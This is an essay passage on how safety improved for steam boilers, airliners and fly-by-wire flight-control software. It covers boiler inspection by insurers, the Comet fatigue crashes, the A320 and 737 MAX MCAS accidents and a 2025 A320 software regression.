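Summaries of Leveson's paper often repeat that boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States in 1905. The paper gives these totals but not the number of boilers in either country, so the figures don't show accident rates.

Nobody knows exactly how many steam boilers Britain had. The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz writes in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* that there was no general census of British steam engines. Insurers estimated that there were about 120,000 boilers by the late 1880s.

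The year 1905 was also unusually bad in America. The *List of boiler explosions* includes one at a shoe factory in Massachusetts, which killed 58 people, and one on the warship USS *Bennington*, which killed 66. If the total of 383 includes both, they account for about a third of it. The remaining 259 deaths would still be more than 18 times the British figure.

Fressoz gives rates for an earlier period, 1882 to 1892, which make a fairer comparison:

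| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Britain | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

The British rates depend on the insurers' estimates, but those would have to be very wrong to explain a twelvefold difference in deaths. Germany had about as many boilers as the United States but about a ninth as many explosions.

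Some of the difference came from how people used the boilers. American sawmills, scattered through forests, often ran on poor machinery with hardly any supervision. Woodworking mills accounted for 47 of the 170 explosions that Scientific American reported. Leaving out a similar share of explosions would lower the American rate from 20 to about 14, still nearly three times the British rate.

Leveson credits Britain's improvement to high standards that were "finally enforced" late in the century. According to Fressoz, insurance companies, rather than government, were mainly responsible for the improvement, and the first regulations for industrial boilers came only in 1902. From 1859 the companies sold boiler owners insurance and inspections together. One company charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and only 3 shillings to insure it. Its engineers came five times a year, looked inside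 the boiler once, recorded how far corrosion had gone and proposed repairs.

In the 1860s about 6 in every 10,000 British boilers exploded each year, but only about 2 in 10,000 of those that insurers inspected. Careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance, so inspection may not explain the whole difference. But explosions across the country fell from the 1870s onward, as inspection spread, even though the number of boilers was growing.

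France had regulated boilers since 1823, with a legal minimum thickness and yearly government inspections. Yet in the 1860s French boilers exploded at about the same rate as British boilers overall, and so at a higher rate than insured British ones. French inspectors looked only at the outside and mostly checked that the boiler had the required devices, which would not reveal a plate rusting from within. How closely inspectors examined a boiler seems to have mattered more than whether they worked for the state.

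So the same technology had very different safety records in different countries at the same time. If time and experience were enough to make boilers safe, the American rate should have been close to the British and German ones. America also had the knowledge, since the Franklin Institute had done its experiments there half a century earlier. But most American factories had no one with the authority or the financial interest to make owners apply it.

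Steamboats were becoming safer before the government did anything effective, and American factory boilers eventually became safe, as a defender of the growing-pains argument can fairly point out. Boilermakers and crews do learn from experience without being forced to. But the dangerous stage had no standard length, and in American factories it lasted for decades after other countries had shown how to shorten it.

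### How far software resembles a boiler

Leveson's main parallel is that software lagged behind computer hardware as boilers had lagged behind steam engines. Hardware had improved as fast as steam engines once did, but methods for writing dependable programs had not kept up. She compared two computer systems for shutting down a nuclear reactor. The one at Ontario Hydro, a Canadian utility, had about 6,000 lines of simple code, so engineers could analyse it thoroughly as well as test it. The one planned for Sizewell B in England had 100,000 lines and handled ordinary control as well as shutdown. Combining the two functions broke an old rule of reactor design that a safety device should be independent of the equipment it guards against.

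She also thought some software safety methods resembled the lead plugs because they relied on untested ideas about why things fail. Her example was voting between versions of a program written by different programmers, who tend to make the same mistakes.

Her other parallels are about training and blame. Steam-engine owners hired untrained operators and then blamed them for explosions, while the designers mostly escaped criticism. Leveson saw the same thing after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when many people blamed the operators although the plant's computer was hours behind in printing alarms they needed within minutes. She also complained that people without proper training in software, or in the machines it controlled, were writing safety-critical programs.

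I find the parallels about people the most convincing, because they don't depend on how the machine works. An inspector paid by the boat owner has the same reason to overlook a bad program as a bad boiler. The technical parallels are weaker, for two reasons.

Boilers all obey the same physics, so when the Franklin Institute's researchers burst a few in a quarry, they learned something about boilers everywhere. The 1852 pressure test worked because the strain on the metal rises steadily with the pressure. A boiler that holds at 150 psi will almost certainly hold at 100. Programs have no such safety margin. A scheduling program that handles 150 flights correctly may still fail with 100 if two of them have the same number. Leveson wanted software engineering to develop its own scientific foundations, including a better understanding of how programmers make mistakes. That could improve programming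 in general, but it would not provide a test like the one used on boilers.

Boilers also wear out, and the British insurers succeeded largely by finding corrosion before it became dangerous. Software needs a new inspection mainly when someone changes it or starts using it differently. It is also easier to repair, because a fix usually doesn't require sending someone to each machine, as the insurers had to do with boilers.

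But every copy of a program also has the same fault until that correction arrives. Boilers mostly failed one at a time. Thousands exploded in the nineteenth century, and ASME, the American engineering society that later wrote the country's boiler code, notes that the damage was mostly local, so engineers could keep learning from failures for a hundred years. Leveson doubted that learning this way would be acceptable for computers controlling systems that could cause large-scale destruction, where "even a few accidents may be disastrous".

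## Airliners

Airliners are the strongest case for the growing-pains argument. A single crash can kill hundreds of people, far more than most boiler explosions did, but engineers still learned from crashes, and flying is now one of the safest ways to travel. The accident rate has fallen enormously over decades, and investigators often recorded which crash led to which change.

### How far the accident rate fell

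Commercial aeroplanes had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown, according to *Book Review* (2017) by John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol. He calculates that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. He gives no source for the 1929 count and doesn't say which country it covers. It is probably the United States, since the world's jets now fly roughly 35 billion miles a year, which would mean about 35,000 crashes at the 1929 rate.

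Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* cites Boeing data showing that the fatal accident rate for jets fell from more than 35 per million departures in 1959 to fewer than five in 1969. So few jets flew in 1959 that a handful of crashes could produce a very high rate, but the rate kept falling after traffic had grown.

Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at MIT, has the best long series. He divides passenger deaths by passenger boardings, because he thinks travellers want to know their chance of dying once they hold a boarding pass. His count includes deliberate attacks as well as accidents. MIT News, in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, gives his results:

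| Years | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk has fallen by about 7% a year, which halves it every ten years. A passenger in 2018–2022 was about 39 times safer than one in 1968–1977.

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board in 2025. The number of deaths was twice the average for 2021–2025. Two crashes caused more than three quarters of those deaths: Air India Flight 171 crashed just after take-off, and a regional jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington.

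Other organisations count the same year differently. ICAO, the United Nations agency for aviation, reported only four fatal accidents, with 387 deaths. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 67 deaths on board, mainly because it leaves out Air India 171, whose cause was still undetermined. Comparisons between years should therefore use one organisation's count, though even that can become less consistent over time. IATA counts an accident when the damage exceeds $1 million or a tenth of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. It has not adjusted the threshold for inflation since 2005, so its total now includes less severe accidents.

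Longer averages suggest that 2025 did not reverse the trend. In Boeing's data, the fatal accident rate was 60% lower in 2016–2025 than in the previous ten years. The number of fatal accidents fell by about half even though departures rose by 22%. IATA's five-year rate improved from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. That is slower than Barnett's halving every ten years, although he counts deaths rather than fatal accidents.

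### How the Comet crashes changed aircraft design

The de Havilland Comet entered service with the British airline BOAC in May 1952 as the first jet airliner. A year later one broke up in a storm near Calcutta, killing 43 people. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* recounts that a court of inquiry blamed the storm or the pilot's handling of the aircraft in it. On 10 January 1954 another Comet broke up in good weather near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35.

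BOAC stopped flying its Comets while engineers looked for weaknesses. They modified several parts without knowing which, if any, had failed. According to Engineers Ireland, the Comets were back in service within ten weeks of the crash. Sixteen days later one broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people on board.

The Naples wreckage lay about 1,000 metres down, out of reach, so investigators needed the wreckage from Elba. Naval crews searched the seabed with underwater television cameras, which nobody had used for this purpose before. By the end of August 1954 they had recovered 70% of the aircraft, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. Scientists at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory at Farnborough, pieced the fragments together to work out which part had broken first.

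Meanwhile they tested another Comet to destruction. An airliner's cabin swells slightly each time the crew pressurises it and relaxes after landing. Repeated stress can cause fatigue, cracking metal that would easily survive a single load. The scientists put the Comet in a tank holding 200,000 gallons of water and filled the cabin with water too. They then forced in about a hundred gallons more to imitate the pressure of a flight, while jacks flexed the wings, as Learning on Screen's newsreel commentary describes. A cabin full of compressed air would have exploded, but water hardly compresses, so the cabin only split and they could examine the crack.

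The cabin failed after about 3,000 pressure cycles, counting those from its earlier flights. The Elba aircraft had made only about 1,290 flights. In de Havilland's own tests, a section of cabin had lasted 18,000 cycles. But the company had first overloaded that section to prove its strength, which slightly stretched the metal where the stress was highest and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in ordinary Comets. As a result, a careful test made the aircraft look much safer than it was.

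The damage to the wreckage matched the damage in the tank. The Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks* describes a recovered piece of roof with cracks around the openings for radio aerials. The government told Parliament in February 1955 that the court of inquiry had blamed fatigue of the pressure cabin for the Elba crash (Hansard, 1955). Without the wreckage from the Naples crash, the court could not be certain of its cause.

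De Havilland then redesigned the aircraft, but the improved Comet 4 came four years after the grounding, when Boeing and Douglas were already taking over the market. Their engineers could read about what had destroyed the Comet. Regulators also had to change the rules, because the original cabin had been stronger than the rules required, as the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYP, Sunday 10 January 1954* notes.

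Regulators had to change the rules on fatigue more than once, as FAA (2011) describes. At first, a manufacturer could estimate how long a part would last and replace it before then. Later rules required structures that would hold even if one part broke. After a crack in the tail of a Boeing 707 caused a crash in 1977, regulators moved towards assuming that cracks are present, calculating how fast they grow and requiring inspections often enough to catch them.

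### Investigators, near misses and hazards

The Comet inquiry was independent, meaning that its investigators had neither made nor operated the aircraft. A judge led it, and a government laboratory did much of the science. The coroners' juries that investigated boiler explosions were also independent, but they rarely understood boilers. Even a formal court can miss the cause, as the first Comet inquiry did.

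In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can recommend changes after a crash but cannot impose them, because the FAA makes the rules. This separation lets the board criticise the FAA as well as the airline, but it also lets the FAA choose not to act on a recommendation.

An international treaty requires countries to investigate accidents and report on them. IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of the reports the treaty requires for accidents from 2019 to 2023. African countries completed 19% and had by far the highest accident rate, but elsewhere the link between completing reports and having fewer accidents is weak. The group of former Soviet states had the highest completion rate, 81%, and the second-highest accident rate. North Asia, which includes China, completed 67% and had the lowest accident rate. One likely reason for the weak link is that a country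 benefits from investigations abroad, because the aircraft it buys include the resulting changes.

As crashes became rarer, investigators had fewer to learn from, so they turned to near misses. In his review of Carl Macrae's book on the subject, Downer mentions a 747 that cleared a hotel near Heathrow by a few feet in fog in 1989. That near miss was impossible to overlook, but an air traffic controller who almost confuses two flights may never realise how close they came to disaster, and may prefer not to mention it if he does.

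A crash in 1974 showed American officials how dangerous such silence could be. A United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn other airlines' pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the FAA. Pilots have more reason to confess to NASA than to the FAA, which can take away their licences. NASA removes the names before it shares a report, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

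The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which officials and the industry set up in the late 1990s, looks for hazards before they cause a crash. Its members include the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions. They study past accidents and data from ordinary flights, then agree on changes and check whether airlines adopt them. For example, if flight recorders show that the ground-collision warning keeps sounding at the same point on the way into an airport, the team can press for a different route.

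The journalist and pilot James Fallows calculated in 2022 that US airlines had carried passengers on more than ten billion journeys in over 13 years, with two deaths in accidents. It is hard to say how much the safety team contributed to this record, because aircraft and training were improving too.

The Washington collision of January 2025 ended that run, killing 67 people across the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the FAA's data already contained thousands of cases of helicopters and airliners coming too close near that airport. Aviation's reporting systems had collected the kind of evidence they exist to provide, but nobody had used it to move the helicopter route.

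### Downer's explanation

According to Boeing, Western-built commercial jets have flown just under two billion hours in total since 1959. Showing a failure rate below one per billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure, so even a component that had flown unchanged on all of those jets and never failed would not have enough hours.

Downer nevertheless thinks that the critical systems in modern airliners fail less than once in a billion hours. A crash record can support such an estimate. For example, if an airliner had 100 systems that could each destroy it, and such failures destroyed one aircraft every ten million hours, each system would fail disastrously about once in a billion hours on average. But this calculation is possible only after a large fleet has flown for years.

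To explain how engineers achieved a reliability that they couldn't test for, Downer begins, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, with what a test leaves out. To build something that fails only once in 10,000 hours, engineers must understand everything likely to happen to it in that time. For one failure in 100,000 hours, they must also understand conditions ten times rarer. Over a billion hours, some combination of weather, wear and use that nobody thought to test will almost certainly matter.

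He answers that manufacturers tested what they could and then spent decades learning from failures in service. This worked because they kept to a stable design, so lessons from one model carried over to the next. They delayed or gave up new materials and layouts that promised large commercial advantages. They also paid for research into failures and accepted findings that they were at fault.

Regulators can enforce only part of this. They can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification of an old one, but they can't define exactly what counts as a light modification. Much therefore depends on managers' judgement, because they have to turn down profitable ideas that they can't prove are dangerous.

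Downer fears that Boeing has lost some of that judgement. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because workers had left out bolts, a mistake that a subtle gap in knowledge doesn't explain. Downer warns against concluding too much from one incident, but he sees it, along with the earlier 737 MAX crashes, as a sign that the company's priorities have changed. If so, a good record can decline when people stop doing what produced it.

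In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer argues that other industries will find these practices much harder to copy than people assume. Airlines fly thousands of similar aircraft tens of millions of times a year. Few other dangerous machines provide so much experience with a single design.

### Other explanations

Engines, radar and training might explain most of the fall in accidents, with crash investigations contributing little. The Second World War gave air forces turbine engines, pressurised cabins and radar, and Werfelman credits these with some of the early improvement in civil flying. Military crews tried out this technology before airlines received it, and the accidents they had in doing so don't appear in the airlines' figures.

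Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) makes the case for technology by sorting jets into four generations:

| Generation | In service from | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 |
| Second | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays and terrain warnings | 0.14 |
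| Fourth | 1988 | Computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

Each generation introduced new technology and had fewer crashes, which seems to count against Downer's argument. But Airbus begins each generation's curve only in its tenth year of service, which leaves out the years when an unfamiliar design should cause the most trouble. The figures also come from different years (about 1981 for the first generation, about 2008 for the second, and 2025 for the third and fourth), so some of the difference reflects better training and air traffic control. Comparing the third and fourth generations is fairer, though the airlines that fly the older jets may differ in other ways. Airbus also has an interest in the result, because its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

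Airbus's figures for particular kinds of accident are better evidence. Terrain warnings and better navigation displays should prevent accidents in which a working aircraft flies into the ground, and third-generation jets had 87% fewer fatal accidents of this kind per flight than second-generation jets. The computers in fourth-generation jets guard against the crew losing control in flight, and those jets had 91% fewer fatal accidents of that kind. Period and airline still affect these figures, but it would be a coincidence if they produced such large falls in just the accidents that the equipment targets.

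But as with boilers, technology can't be the only explanation, because airlines in different countries have very different safety records with similar aircraft. Barnett sorted countries into three groups by safety record, and in 2018–2022 the risk per boarding was 36.5 times higher in the worst group than in the best. Part of the gap comes from older aircraft and from turboprops, which have more accidents than jets. But among jets alone, African airlines had 5.4 accidents per million flights in 2021–2025, against a world average of about 1.

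Training probably accounts for some of that gap. In the 1970s, airlines began teaching crews to share information and to challenge a captain who was making a mistake. Simulators let pilots practise an engine failure without risking an aircraft. Boeing lists 42 fatal accidents since 1959 on flights for training, testing, demonstration or moving an empty aircraft, none of them in the last ten years.

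These explanations partly overlap with Downer's, because some of the changes were themselves responses to crashes. Engineers designed terrain warnings because crews kept flying working aircraft into hills, and airlines changed how crews talk to each other after investigators found that junior pilots had noticed a problem but failed to press the point. Better engines fit Downer's explanation less well, since much of the progress came from military and commercial demand for power and economy. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributed. There is good evidence that responses to crashes were a large cause of the improvement in airliners, but not that they were the only one.

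### Were the deaths necessary?

People knew about metal fatigue before the Comet crashed. In 1948, Nevil Shute, an aircraft engineer turned novelist, had published *No Highway*, about a scientist who predicts that fatigue will make an airliner crash. The Crown's lawyer opened the Comet inquiry by citing the novel, according to Time's *Science*. Farnborough was already testing new civil aircraft for fatigue whenever it could get them, according to a statement its scientists prepared for the newsreel, also held by Learning on Screen.

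Nobody knew that the Comet's cabin would fail so soon. De Havilland had tested it for fatigue with reassuring results, so the mistake that killed people near Calcutta and Elba was hard to foresee. The mistake that killed 21 more near Naples was easier to foresee. After two Comets had broken up in the air, the authorities let the rest fly again without knowing the cause, although they needed no new science to keep them grounded.

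Other crashes had even clearer warnings. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and the floor above it partly collapsed, damaging the controls. The crew landed safely. The FAA let the manufacturer handle the repair by informal agreement instead of ordering it. In 1974 the same kind of door came off another DC-10 near Paris, and the crash killed all 346 people on board.

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied disasters in the 1970s and concluded that unheeded warnings always came before them. Downer disagrees in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010). He thinks some accidents happen because engineers hold a reasonable, well-supported belief that turns out to be wrong. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost 18 feet of its cabin roof over Hawaii in 1988. A flight attendant died and 65 people were injured.

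Engineers already knew that the skin on some early 737s cracked. They believed that the cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them, and that if the skin did tear, metal straps would confine the hole to a small panel or two. But on the Aloha aircraft, salt water had crept between the sheets of metal and corroded them, many small cracks had formed, and the roof tore away all at once. The known cracking was a warning, in a sense, but engineers had good reason to think it minor. The safety board also criticised the airline's maintenance, so Aloha is not a pure example of an unforeseeable accident.

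Downer's argument is a useful check on hindsight. Investigators can always find a crack or a memo that seems to predict the crash, but engineers see thousands of such signs that come to nothing. The argument doesn't excuse the Naples or Paris crashes, though, because an alarming event had already happened to the same type of aircraft before each one. In such cases the deaths mostly forced people to act on what they already knew or had good reason to suspect.

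Countries that develop their airlines later can avoid many of the early crashes. China, for example, could learn about metal fatigue from the Comet crashes rather than from crashes of its own. Fallows describes how China's airlines went from very dangerous to very safe with help from Boeing, the FAA, the US safety board and American airlines.

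## Flight-control software

In an older airliner, cables and hydraulics link the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces. The software can keep the aircraft within safe limits, but it can also crash an otherwise sound aircraft. One might therefore expect this software to have had a deadly early phase, as boilers and the first jets did.

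### A slow introduction

Manufacturers gave computers control in stages, as three engineers from the French manufacturer Aerospatiale describe in *The Avionics Handbook* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001). Concorde had electrical controls, but they used analogue circuits rather than software and had a mechanical back-up. In the early 1980s the Airbus A310 used digital computers for its slats, flaps and spoilers. If those computers failed, the crew had more work to do but could still fly the aircraft. Airbus then put software in charge of the main controls on the A320, which regulators certified in early 1988.

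Airbus designed the A320 to keep flying if any one flight-control computer failed. It has two elevator and aileron computers and three spoiler and elevator computers, and the two types use different processors and separately written programs. Each computer has two halves that check each other. If they disagree, that computer drops out and another takes over. Separately written programs can still share a mistake, so Airbus also kept mechanical links to the rudder and the tailplane. MacKenzie thought this kind of caution had kept software's death toll low.

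Regulators also wanted evidence about how engineers had written the programs. Most manufacturers provide it by following DO-178, a standard that the American aviation body RTCA first published in the early 1980s. Engineers start by asking what the worst effect of a software failure would be, and the answer determines how much checking they must do. The current version, DO-178C (2011), has five levels:

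| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major, with possible injuries or much more work for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

At Level A, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program should extend the spoilers if the aircraft is on the ground and the throttles are at idle. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false and one with only the second false. This takes a great deal of work in a program with thousands of decisions.

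DO-178 prescribes development and verification work. It doesn't require developers to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours, which testing can't do, and nobody knows exactly what failure rate the prescribed work achieves. The work mainly checks that a program meets its requirements, so it is much less help when the requirements themselves are wrong and code that does exactly what the engineers specified is still dangerous.

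### The A320's early crashes

Three A320s crashed within four years of the type's entry into service. On 26 June 1988, an Air France crew flew a new one carrying passengers over an air show at Habsheim in eastern France. It hit trees beyond the runway, and three of the 136 people on board died. French investigators blamed the crew for flying too low and too slowly with the engines at idle, and for adding power too late. They found that the engines had accelerated as designed, though the captain insisted that they had been slow to respond.

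On 14 February 1990, an Indian Airlines A320 approached Bangalore in an autopilot mode that kept its engines at idle. It lost speed and came down short of the runway, killing 92 of the 146 people on board. The inquiry blamed the pilots for not adding power in time. One theory is that a pilot triggered that mode by turning the altitude knob when he meant to turn the vertical-speed knob.

The third crash, near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992, killed 87 of the 96 people on board. Investigators could not establish the cause, but their leading explanation was that the crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet per minute, and entered 33 without noticing that the autopilot was set to vertical speed, where 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute. The airline had not fitted a ground-proximity warning system. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed with all four digits,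 so that pilots would not mistake it for an angle.

None of these inquiries found that the code had departed from its specification. They mostly blamed the crews, much as steam-engine owners had blamed their operators. But a display that uses the same two digits for a gentle descent and a very steep one invites mistakes, and whoever specified it shares the responsibility.

A crash at Warsaw in September 1993 was more clearly a failure of specification. To stop pilots from deploying the spoilers or reverse thrust in the air, Airbus had specified that neither would work until the aircraft had weight on both main landing-gear legs or its wheels were spinning fast enough. A Lufthansa crew banked into an expected crosswind and landed on one leg on a very wet runway. For about nine seconds the software operated as if the aircraft were still in the air. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway,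 and two people died.

Faults in the code have also caused incidents. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 climbed about 3,000 feet without a command from its crew, because its software had started using data from a sensor that had failed four years earlier. The crew regained control and nobody was hurt.

The A320's early safety record was poor for a new airliner of its time. Airbus had delivered about 250 of them by the end of 1991. If each made about 2,000 flights a year from delivery, the fleet had completed perhaps 700,000 flights by the time of the Strasbourg crash. With three fatal crashes, that is a rate of about four per million flights. Three crashes are too few for a precise rate, but even a quarter of that rate would be far above the 0.04 per million that Airbus now reports for this generation of jets. The first fly-by-wire airliner did have a high rate of fatal crashes in its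 early years, but mostly because of miscommunication between crews and automation, and seldom because of bad code.

The protections built into the software probably prevented more deaths than its faults caused, as the much lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents in fourth-generation jets suggests. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) reports no such accident on an Airbus in the past ten years, but one significant upset every two years.

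Learning from accidents like the one at Strasbourg has been slower. The crew was flying an approach without vertical guidance from the airport's equipment. According to Airbus, such approaches make up 10% of landings by its aircraft but more than 85% of accidents in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. Airbus sells a function that makes these approaches look to the crew like ordinary guided landings. More than thirty years after Strasbourg, 17% of the A320 fleet has it.

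### How MCAS grew

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient version of the A320. The main controls still used cables and hydraulics, as on earlier 737s, but the engines were larger and sat higher and further forward. When the nose pointed steeply up, the engine casings produced extra lift. This made the control column feel lighter as the aircraft came close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift, but regulations require that the pilot should have to pull harder. Boeing therefore added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the tailplane to push the nose down.

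The first version of MCAS acted only when both the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and the g-force were high, as in a tight turn. It could tilt the tailplane by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, flight tests showed that the MAX also needed help at low speeds, where g-forces are not high, so Boeing dropped the g-force condition. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the tailplane has less effect at low speed. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up, MCAS could act again five seconds later.

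After this change, one wrong signal was enough to make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The 737 has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing engineer had asked in a 2015 email whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

Boeing accepted the reliance on one sensor because it counted on the pilots as the back-up. It rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, and designers may rely on one sensor for a function with that rating. In choosing the rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds, and he described the result as catastrophic.

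The National Transportation Safety Board later found another weakness in Boeing's testing, which had measured how pilots reacted to unexpected tailplane movement without the other effects of a failed angle-of-attack sensor. In a real failure, a stall warning shakes the control column, and the captain's and first officer's instruments show different speeds and heights. Pilots also couldn't recognise MCAS by name, because Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave it out of their manual. The FAA's original safety assessment of MCAS still described the weaker version.

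On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a second-hand sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The captain trimmed it back up more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed less. The aircraft hit the sea and all 189 people on board died.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 just after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew recognised what was happening and cut the electrical power to the tailplane, as Boeing now advised. But the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tailplane stopped the pilots from turning it by hand. They apparently switched the power back on, MCAS acted again and the aircraft dived into the ground. The crash killed all 157 people on board, bringing the total to 346.

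In both crashes, the MCAS code did what Boeing had specified, so counting bugs or checking every line against the requirements would have revealed nothing wrong. The danger came from the requirements and the assumptions about sensors and pilots. Downer attributes both crashes to avoidable design shortcomings, unlike the subtle surprises that usually cause technical failures in jets.

The MAX did have one relevant software fault. Boeing had intended every MAX to warn its crew when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020. Neither aircraft that crashed had a working warning. A warning might have helped the crews diagnose the failure, but it would not have stopped MCAS.

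Airbus had already encountered a related problem. In 2008 a Qantas A330 suddenly pitched down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people, after one of its three air-data units sent false angle-of-attack spikes. According to *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart made the computers respond as if the aircraft were stalling. Australian investigators published their final report in December 2011, a few months after Boeing launched the MAX. The MAX's designers therefore had a public example of how bad angle-of-attack data could make software push the nose down.

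### Why the first MAX crash did not prevent the second

Boeing knew within days that bad sensor data had probably triggered MCAS on the Lion Air flight. On 6 November 2018 it reminded pilots of the procedure for a tailplane that moves without a command, and the FAA made the instruction compulsory the next day. Boeing also began revising the software, but airlines kept flying the aircraft and relied on pilots to correct any further malfunction, which the Lion Air pilots had not managed to do.

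In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, if nobody corrected MCAS, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of some 45 years, or an average of one every three years. The agency thought warning pilots would control the risk while Boeing finished the software, but the second crash came 132 days after the first.

Indonesian investigators published their final report in October 2019, seven months after the Ethiopian crash. They did excellent work on a chain of causes that included the faulty sensor repair and the airline's maintenance, but the report came too late to help decide the most urgent question, whether to keep flying during the investigation. The authorities had less excuse for misjudging that than after the second Comet broke up near Elba, because this time they knew roughly what had failed. They overestimated how well pilots would deal with it.

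In Boeing and the FAA's favour, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the day before the Lion Air crash and landed safely. But an extra pilot happened to be in the cockpit and helped them find the switches that cut power to the tailplane. The crew's incomplete report did not lead mechanics to the cause. American and French investigators also thought that the Ethiopian inquiry had paid too little attention to the pilots' actions. Their criticism had some merit, because slowing the aircraft would have made the tailplane easier to move by hand. Still, a back-up that works only for an unusually well-staffed or quick crew isn't adequate for a failure that can destroy the aircraft.

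Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares the readings from its two angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises, and never pushes the nose down with more force than the pilot can counter by pulling back. None of these changes required a scientific discovery. Engineers had long known that they should compare sensor readings before using them to move the controls.

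### The A320 software reversal of 2025

The A320's flight-control software has continued to change since 1988. Regulators have sometimes made changes compulsory. The FAA, for example, required airlines to install version L97+ to correct an unsafe condition (background in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes*). Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) presents a later version, L104, as a way to reduce loss of control. When certain systems fail, the A320 falls back on a simpler control mode with fewer protections. L104 limited how far a crew could raise the nose in that mode and kept other protections working after failures that used to switch them off.

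On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 with L104 was flying from Cancún to Newark, at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico in smooth air, when it pitched down without a command. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent after four or five seconds. According to the safety board's account, reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but the jolt caused minor injuries to 18 passengers and four flight attendants. The crew diverted to Tampa. The event probably happened as one ELAC took over from the other, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* by BEA, the French accident investigation agency.

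Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls needed. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, for example turning a 0 into a 1. According to SIDC, Airbus had tested many possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts, and this was the only one it could not rule out. SIDC doubts that the Sun was the cause, because no solar proton storm was in progress on the day of the incident, and thinks a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely.

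Aircraft have always flown through such particles, so their presence alone does not explain why L104 was vulnerable when its predecessor was not. The system-safety specialist Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, suggested that L104 might contain a new rule that moves the elevator in certain conditions, and that a corrupted value could make those conditions appear true. He could not rule out a difference in the hardware. In the same source, another contributor guessed that programmers had added a function without protecting the data it used. Guidance for aviation software already recommends protections against flipped bits, such as storing three copies of critical values. If either software explanation is right, the update introduced a regression, because its new safety feature created another way for the aircraft to become unsafe.

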